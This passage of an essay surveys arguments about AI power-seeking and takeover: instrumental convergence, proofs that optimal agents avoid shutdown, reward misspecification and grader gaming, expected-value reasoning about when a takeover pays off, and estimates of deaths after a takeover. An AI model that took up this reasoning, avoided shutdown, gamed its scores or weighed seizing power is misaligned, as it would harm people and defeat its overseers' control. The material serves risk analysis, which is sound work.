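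Bales and colleagues reply that history has many examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. Hacking, persuasion and weapons design do not seem to require such self-examination either. And a system that did reflect would need some standard for judging its goals. If it used the goals it already had, it would probably approve of them. Müller and Cannon could answer that any mind able to reflect would discover moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom had already argued that, even if such truths exist, a system could lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The replies show that a dangerous system of this kind is possible, but not how likely one is.

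### Why most goals make power useful

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The comparison is a little misleading, since many people associate sociopaths with cruelty and the robot would be indifferent.

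Bostrom called this idea *instrumental convergence*. His list of things that would help with almost any goal includes survival, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, for example, but most people file one because failing to would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want.

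Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because no number would be enough, it would turn whatever it could reach into paperclips and the machinery for making them. Bostrom pointed out that a modest goal might not prevent this. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips couldn't be completely certain that it had made no mistake, so it would keep gathering more resources to check.

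This second version assumes that checking has no downside. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of an uncorrected mistake starts at 1%, and every check halves it. The first check is then worth 0.005, the next 0.0025, and so on, never reaching zero, so the AI never stops. But if each check also takes away even a millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after 13. The example shows that a harmless-sounding goal can justify unlimited acquisition when nothing else matters to the AI. It doesn't show that training would produce a goal this pure, or that the AI could defeat the people who objected.

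Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is never failing to pursue a goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a system that compares plans by how well they serve its current goal would still rank a plan in which it loses that goal near the bottom.

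### Proofs about power-seeking

These arguments rely on stories, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted proofs. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for moving that collects as much reward as possible over time. They defined the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

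*Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))*

*V(s)* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R(s)* is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. If it can choose which of two states to settle in, it picks the better one and can expect 2/3. With 99 states to choose from, it can expect 0.99, so having more options gives it more power.

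Shutdown leaves an agent with one option. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in any of nine other states. If ten different rewards are shuffled among these ten states in every possible way, the highest reward falls on "off" in only a tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, a patient agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments where shutdown is permanent, avoiding it maximises long-run average reward for most shuffled versions of any reward function. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

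The proofs cover perfect policies in finite models, while real systems are imperfect and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and wrote that nobody yet understood formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Nor is moving to a more powerful state always the best choice. A traveller can reach more cities from a big airport than from a local station, but most journeys don't start with a trip to the airport. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the more powerful state is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

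In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a broader objection. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power is useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, is useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Catastrophe requires the third claim, which is the strongest, and he thinks most of the arguments support only the first.

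He tests the proofs with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. If so, there is an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how agents will respond to shutdown.

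This is a good objection to counting, because a real system acts on the goal it has, not on shuffled versions of it. Turner and colleagues also accepted that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. The proofs are still a useful warning about off switches, because a system that already has a goal people would want to correct will often have a reason to prevent the correction.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what would follow if an AI's desires were random. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and proved that, if she has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. So if she could only seize resources or leave them alone, we should give each a probability of one half.

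With three or more options, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Sia values an act *A* by its expected utility:

*EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P(W if A)*

Here *D(W)* is how much she desires the outcome *W*, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If her desires are random and follow a bell curve, the spread of *EU(A)* is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An uncertain act mixes outcomes she likes with outcomes she dislikes, so it tends to rank in the middle. An act with a certain outcome is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The effect can be modest, as in one of Gallow's illustrations, where Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

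He also found biases towards Sia keeping her desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default. As he points out, whether something is worth pursuing depends on what must be given up to get it. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to take over the world would delay her.

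The weak point is how Gallow models random desires. In his model, how much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes a very similar one. Real goals are not like that, because a system that values a thousand new proofs will usually value a thousand and one slightly more, and resources will help it get them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could find, and that anyone who objected should propose another. That is fair, but the best answer is probably that AI systems get their goals from training, so we can't work out what those goals will be from his calculation or from the proofs about shuffled rewards.

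### Goals that leave something out

Developers rarely manage to specify everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system optimises a goal that leaves something out.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to divide a budget of 10 between roads (*x*) and clinics (*y*). Each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before, so the true value of a division is √*x* + √*y*. But the city tells the system to maximise only √*x*.

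| Roads (*x*) | Clinics (*y*) | System's score, √*x* | True value, √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the city starts with too few roads, a weak system that stops at (5, 5) does exactly what people wanted. A stronger one continues to (9, 1) and then (10, 0). The last move raises its score by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84. The stronger system does more damage only because it is better at raising its score, not because it is hostile to clinics.

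Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens quite generally. In their model, people value several things, the system's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the system settles into a final state, everything its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

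The damage here is limited, and not necessarily disastrous, because the city cannot have fewer than zero clinics. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, trade-offs must get worse as they continue, so that increasing any one good eventually sacrifices more value than it adds. At least one omitted good must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimisation eventually drives the true value below any given level.

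They illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they can include only two of these in its goal. Whichever two they choose, total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found remedies. If the system has to leave everything outside its goal unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because nobody can list everything the system should leave alone. People could instead keep revising the goal to include whatever currently matters most. This works in the model if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere when they revise its goal. A very capable system could break the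 last two conditions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works on another remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers usually shape a modern AI system's goals through the scores it gets in reinforcement learning, rather than by writing down a formula as the city did. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this training can go wrong.

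The score used to train a system may reward the wrong thing. Researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming this would lead it to win races. It learned to steer in circles and collect the same points over and over. Or the score may be fine, but the system learns a goal that matches it only during training. In another game, a system had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

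These were small systems playing simple games. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far more capable system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best. It refused at once and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that such models understand instructions much too well to make the mistake Russell imagined.

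But a model's answers to questions about a plan are mainly evidence of what it knows. The city's system could know everything about clinics and still optimize only for roads. Thorstad's stronger point is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody should fear it. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the argument has to show that training will produce badly wrong goals, and the examples from games do not show that.

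The harm can depend heavily on the size of the error. Suppose the system in the city budget example gives clinics half the weight it should, and maximises √*x* + ½√*y*. It then chooses (8, 2), which has a true value of 4.24, only 5% below the best possible. If it leaves clinics out entirely, the result is 29% below the best possible. So a system that gives something somewhat too little weight may be almost harmless.

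However, that result depends on the system's goal having diminishing returns. If the system maximises *x* + 0.99*y*, a unit of money for roads is always worth slightly more than a unit for clinics, so it spends everything on roads, as if clinics had no weight. Whether a small error in a powerful system's goal is harmless or ruinous therefore depends on the goal's mathematical form as well as the size of the error, and nobody can yet determine either from a trained model with any confidence.

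### When a system could override people

A bad goal is dangerous on a large scale only if a system can act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki list what an AI acting on its own would need besides capability, including autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating, strategic skill, and weak safeguards. A very capable system that was isolated and could only answer questions would lack most of these.

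Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. They might become much better than people at useful skills such as persuasion or weapons design. They might become very numerous, because software is easy to copy, and then cooperate. Or people might hand power over to them, for example by giving AI control of an army's drones. Handing over power requires no attack, and companies and armies have strong reasons to do it if the systems work well.

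Even a system with a conflicting goal might not use its power. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI with only a moderate chance of winning a conflict would have less reason to start one. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average, which is more than cooperation only when *p* is above 60%. Greater capability raises *p*, so it can make a cooperative system dangerous without changing its goal. This is why Bostrom warned against relying on an AI that cooperates only because cooperation is useful to it.

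People could also make cooperation worth more to AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) proposes giving sufficiently capable systems basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that they and humanity have more to gain from peace. If cooperation were worth 90 in the example, a takeover would make sense only with a chance of success above 90%. But property would also give the systems resources, which could raise their chance of success. And if a system's goal has no upper limit, no deal people could offer would be worth nearly as much to it as controlling everything. A system that took control could still leave people alive.

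### Capability without goals

Capability might be harmless if a system had no goals of its own. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to, just as most technology now works without wanting anything.

Omohundro thought that self-improvement would push systems towards clear goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever without becoming better off. He expected a system that studied itself to remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value. This argument applies only to systems that have preferences, which a pocket calculator does not. Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it rarely meets anyone who exploits them.

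A better reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals is that doing so makes them useful. Carlsmith argued that systems with goals are good at long, complicated tasks, so developers will either build them deliberately or produce them by accident while training for such tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in 2019 that people could have very advanced AI services without building an agent that pursues goals. Companies have since put a lot of effort into agents, which supports Carlsmith's claim about incentives but doesn't show that Drexler's alternative is impossible.

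The most developed proposal for a capable AI without goals comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of each answer to a question. Given the data and starting assumptions, every question has one correct probability, so a system trained to find it would have no freedom to choose answers for their effects. People could use it for research or to check AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

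If this worked, it would remove the danger that this section describes. A system that doesn't steer towards any outcome in the world has no use for resources and no reason to resist shutdown, however much it knows. In the repaired version of Singer's formula, the chance that the AI itself has a conflicting goal would be close to zero. Yudkowsky's worry about a subroutine with its own aims also applies here, as does Cohen and Hutter's reply.

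One practical objection to a Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, then carries that action out. The combined system would have a goal even though the Scientist AI had none. Another is that a forecast can affect what it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. A system that learned from the results might come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody acted on the answer, which helps as long as the system answers that question and not the original one.

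A malicious person could also ask a Scientist AI how to make a pathogen, so it would need the same safeguards as any other model. A company that sold only careful answers might lose customers to rivals that sold agents. The proposal makes a good case that great capability need not come with dangerous goals, but it is much less convincing as a prediction of what people will build. That may be why Bengio also wants to use a Scientist AI to guard the agents that others make.

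### Whether the argument fits today's models

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote before large language models existed. AI Frontiers argues that today's models are much more humanlike than the AIs in the classic argument, because developers first train them to imitate human text. These models reason well without seeming to maximise anything, and it is hard to imagine one using up the world's resources to recheck its work.

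Amodei made a similar point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejected the idea that training inevitably produces a power-seeking AI, which he thought wrongly assumed a system with a single narrow goal. In his account, models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text. But he thought such models could still be dangerous. For example, a model might learn to rebel from science fiction about AI rebellions, or might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals.

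That last possibility complicates the debate about malice, because a system that learns from human writing learns about hatred and the wish for revenge and might come to imitate them, whereas a system that shared nothing with people would have neither. So the more humanlike models are, the less they are like Omohundro's chess robot, and the more reason there is to ask which humans they resemble.

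More reinforcement learning, however, could make models less humanlike again. AI Frontiers points out that this training rewards reasoning models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. This is closer to how DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned to win at chess with strategies that looked alien to human players.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The scores leave out everything the grader doesn't notice.

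Gaming a test is very different from taking over the world, and a model might learn a few tricks for particular tests without acquiring any general goal. But if it did come to pursue high scores for their own sake, honest work would be only one way to get them. Omohundro described a chess robot whose goal was to increase the number in the register that counted its wins. The robot could change the number directly, without playing chess. After that, the main threat to its goal would be anyone who might change the number back.

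## Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alive

Suppose that AI systems have seized effectively all power because it helps with their goals, and that they do not hate anyone. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI would still kill everyone if it had no concern for people at all. He said on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AI systems use the world's resources for their own purposes and don't care about us.

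### Complete indifference

Living things contain energy that an AI could use. Soares recalled, from a calculation he had done years before, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. By his figure, an AI that captured all of the sun's light would need less than a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as the whole biosphere holds. An indifferent AI would still gain by harvesting the biosphere too, as long as this yielded more energy than it used.

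If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, that alone would kill everyone, because Earth would go dark and freeze.

Paul Christiano, who replied to Soares, thought the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a more plausible cause of death. Waste heat is one such by-product. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which becomes heat, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, if industry run by AI kept doubling energy use from that level, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 doublings, and the planet would be roughly 50°C hotter. The AI would have to keep its machines cool, but if it were indifferent to people, it would have no reason to keep the planet at a temperature they could survive.

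Soares also thought an AI would want to remove humans as a possible source of rivals. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he expected killing them to be easier than watching them forever. One reply to his post pointed out that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Another suggested that an AI could destroy human technology and ignore the people, although many would starve because most people depend on global supply chains. So fear of rivals seems a weak reason for a very powerful AI to kill everyone, but a much stronger one for an AI that is not yet secure.

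People have enormous power over cows and have not wiped them out, which is an obvious objection to the idea that an indifferent AI would wipe out people. Soares answered that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same raw materials into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI might also keep people because it liked them, but then it would not be indifferent.

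*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives comparisons in which a stronger species spares a weaker one. Some wolves leave young baboons alone, probably because the baboons help them find rodents. People could wipe out bees if they tried hard enough, but protect them because they pollinate crops. In both cases the weaker species does something that the stronger one can't do as easily for itself. An AI might need people in the same way at first, to run mines and power stations, but only until it had good enough robots.

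Trade might not save people either. The economic law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), pointed out that the law assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

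### What sparing people would cost

Christiano agreed that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, and put the chance at about 50%. But he thought Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing them. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth.

Most of that gain is time. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to develop its industry more carefully, and Christiano thought this would delay it by something more like a month than a year. The delay has a cost because the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are always moving out of reach. Suppose, roughly in line with current cosmology, that each year of waiting puts one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. Then

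*cost of delay = (months of delay ÷ 12) × (1 ÷ 5 billion)*

For one month, the cost is one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

An AI that left Earth its sunlight would also give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. That share is *r*² ÷ 4*d*², where *r* is Earth's radius (6,400 km) and *d* is its distance from the sun (150 million km). People could survive on much less than Earth receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eight billion people therefore need 800 gigawatts, or about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

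Because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, a very slight preference can decide whether they live. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and *w* the largest share it would be willing to lose. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *w* is zero, the AI kills them however small *c* is. But if *w* is a millionth and *c* is one part in 60 billion, *w* is 60,000 times *c*, and the AI spares them. A slight dislike can also decide the outcome. An AI that would give up a millionth of its resources to be rid of people would kill them even if it gained nothing else by doing so.

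Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many things they hardly care about, such as protecting the environment or showing respect for gods they don't believe in. The world's economic output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100.

Yudkowsky uses money to make the opposite point. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and Earth's share of the sun's light corresponds to $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. The book's supplement adds that most people don't leave out sugar for the nearest anthill, though they would hardly notice the expense. These comparisons show that an AI would not necessarily spare people just because doing so took few resources. But Christiano disputed the claim that an AI would have no wish to spare them, and the comparisons don't establish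 that claim.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, care slightly about weaker creatures. He thinks humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what those creatures want. Evolution did not select people for kindness to other species, whereas developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming so. Christiano also expects most minds to have many messy preferences, which makes it more likely that at least one favours people. He therefore thinks it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than humans.

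Humans are only one species, which is a very small sample, but the other side has no examples. The human record is also only partly reassuring. People have driven many species to extinction despite caring about them a little, usually because saving them was inconvenient or nobody took responsibility for it.

Soares answered that making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely, because it has to care in the right way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives several examples of care that goes wrong. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they could redesign it, they would probably remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might want to redesign people too. Or it might grant every human wish within a small budget, and everyone would die if one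 person wished for it.

This is a better argument against expecting a good future than against expecting people to survive. Christiano replied that anyone trying to help creatures that can talk would normally try something else if the creatures hated the help. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a typical misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself. Two years later, though, he and Yudkowsky still called it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They added that the book's title was not a claim of complete certainty.

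An AI could also care slightly about people without being willing to give up a small share of everything for them. If 10²¹ stars are within reach, one part in 60 billion is still about 17 billion stars. An AI that valued the whole human race as highly as a million stars would care about people in some sense, but it would not give up 17 billion stars by waiting the month. Christiano's argument works only if the AI is willing to give up more for people when it has more resources.

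An AI might also spare people out of self-interest. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even a misaligned superintelligence could have reason to do so if it thought that future observers, such as intelligent aliens or whoever was running a simulation it lived in, might treat it according to how it had treated its makers. Soares finds hopes of this kind implausible. They are speculative, and nobody knows what such observers would want. But sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward could be reason enough to do it.

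### When slight care is not enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to keep control of AI systems, finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die after a takeover. But he lists several ways an AI could care slightly about people and still let them die.

Impatience is one reason an indifferent AI might not spare people. Sparing them would mean a month's delay, which is a tiny loss only for an AI that values the distant future about as much as the present. If an AI's goal loses 1% of its value with every month of waiting, the AI would have to give up 1% to spare people, far more than the millionth it might be willing to give up. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over, since takeovers take time, and more open to a deal with people.

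Competition between AI systems could make an AI give up much more to spare people. Suppose two rivals of equal size are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It ends up with a third of their combined resources instead of half, so sparing people has reduced its share by a third. If both paused, each would lose almost nothing relative to the other, so the danger depends on whether they can agree to pause and trust each other to do it. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, ahead of an AI that didn't care about people at all.

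An AI might also kill people to gain power. It might threaten to kill large numbers of people to make governments give in, or release a disease if it had no safer way to stop people from fighting back. Failed attempts could kill many people too. A weaker AI has more reason to use such methods, because a very powerful one could take control without much violence. Greater capability makes a takeover more likely to succeed, but it may also make a successful takeover less deadly.

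Finally, an AI might never get round to saving people. Organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take almost no resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he does not rule out this failure.

### Two estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of people would die, on average across the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counts some things as death that others might not, such as altering people without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else.

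He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks the AI systems would have about an 85% chance of having at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from care or from self-interest. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for reasons such as impatience and competition. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that people are safe from the expansion. He then raises this a little, partly because the AI systems might care much more than slightly and might not want to expand fast. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

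| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average, if expansion has not killed everyone |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |

The bottom row combines the others. Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die in the 75% of cases without extinction, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25% from extinction.

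An active wish to kill accounts for only about a sixth of the extinction risk in the table, and not all of that is malice, because the category includes AI systems that want to remake people. Greenblatt thinks such a wish could arise because people feature so heavily in an AI's training, but he expects most systems to settle on less specific goals when they reflect. He also mentions that an AI might harm people to threaten someone else, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

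These numbers are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little is especially open to dispute. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction by far the most likely result.

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI, estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He thinks there is a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. If only the last two outcomes involve a takeover, and the middle one kills half of people on average, expected deaths given a takeover are (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or about 89%.

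Levin expects either few deaths or extinction because he thinks people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, either people would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that defences tend to hold and then fail all at once. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths down until there are too many patients, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. He compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

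This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill about half of humanity and stop. Greenblatt's average of 50% doesn't predict that outcome, but half of his expected deaths come from cases in which some people survive. If those cases are less likely than he thinks, survival or extinction must be more likely, and the plane crashes don't show which. Levin's point about resistance is a reason to expect extinction, but only if people could still threaten the AI. A far more capable system might be able to stop them without killing them. Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would weigh gains and losses rationally at all. If he is right, it is much less reassuring that the AI would lose little by sparing people.

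Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between such estimates should change what people do now. Even if everyone lived, the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe.

Based on his figures, goodwill seems to affect human survival more than malice does. If no AI wished to kill people, the chance of extinction after a takeover would fall only from about 25% to about 21%. But if the AI systems had no goodwill towards people and no outside reason to spare them, he would expect everyone to die.

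## Catastrophes that nobody intends

An AI takeover requires at least one system with a goal that conflicts with human interests, but some other catastrophes could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. The planners of the Great Leap Forward did not intend to cause a famine, and people could cause a disaster with AI in much the same way.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual explanations for a disaster, that someone misused the technology or that part of it malfunctioned, cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed also studying *structural risk*, the danger that arises when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives.

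One example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies moved by rail, and their timetables fitted together so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one well-known interpretation, this pushed governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but nobody misused the trains, and they worked as intended.

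AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons can safely wait in a crisis if enough of those weapons would survive a surprise attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile launchers, a government that feared losing its weapons might fire first, even if AI played no part in the fighting.

Competition and career pressure can also make AI systems themselves more dangerous. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the car had detected her early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

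One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether one person could have prevented the harm by acting differently. A terrorist attack doesn't happen if the terrorist stays at home, but if one engineer under this kind of pressure refuses to switch off a brake, a colleague or a rival company may well take a similar risk.

Some of the people involved can still be to blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. The Uber crash seems to have involved both structural causes and negligence.

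### How a small fault spreads

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied industrial disasters after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex he meant that parts affect each other in ways their operators can't foresee, and by tightly coupled he meant that there is so little slack that a problem in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

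A blackout in North America on 14 August 2003 shows how this works. A software fault silenced the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. Without alarms, the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was and didn't reduce the load. The power moved to other lines, which overloaded and shut off too. Soon after four o'clock, the failures spread within minutes as far as New York and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost electricity. Most of the equipment that shut off did so as designed, to prevent damage, but each shutdown put more load on the equipment still running.

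Slack can stop one failure from causing others. Suppose five power lines can each carry 100 units. If each carries 75 and one fails, the other four must carry about 94 each, which they can do. If each carries 85, the other four must carry about 106 each, so they all fail. A company that wants to get more from its equipment has a reason to run the lines at 85, and on most days this looks like good management.

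AI could add both complexity and tight coupling. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through American power, water and other critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. AI might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause worse accidents if many places use the same model. Suppose ten regional grids each rely on an AI system that fails badly one day in a thousand. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in 10³⁰. If they are copies with the same flaw, that chance could be as high as one in a thousand, although the average number of failures is the same.

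The response can also fail. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that delays repairs, which prolongs the failure. Backups that look separate may also depend on the same network.

Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. Commercial aviation is evidence against the most pessimistic version of his theory, because flying has become extremely safe even though airliners are complex and tightly coupled. Investigators study each crash and regulators make airlines apply the lessons, but this method requires crashes that are small enough to learn from.

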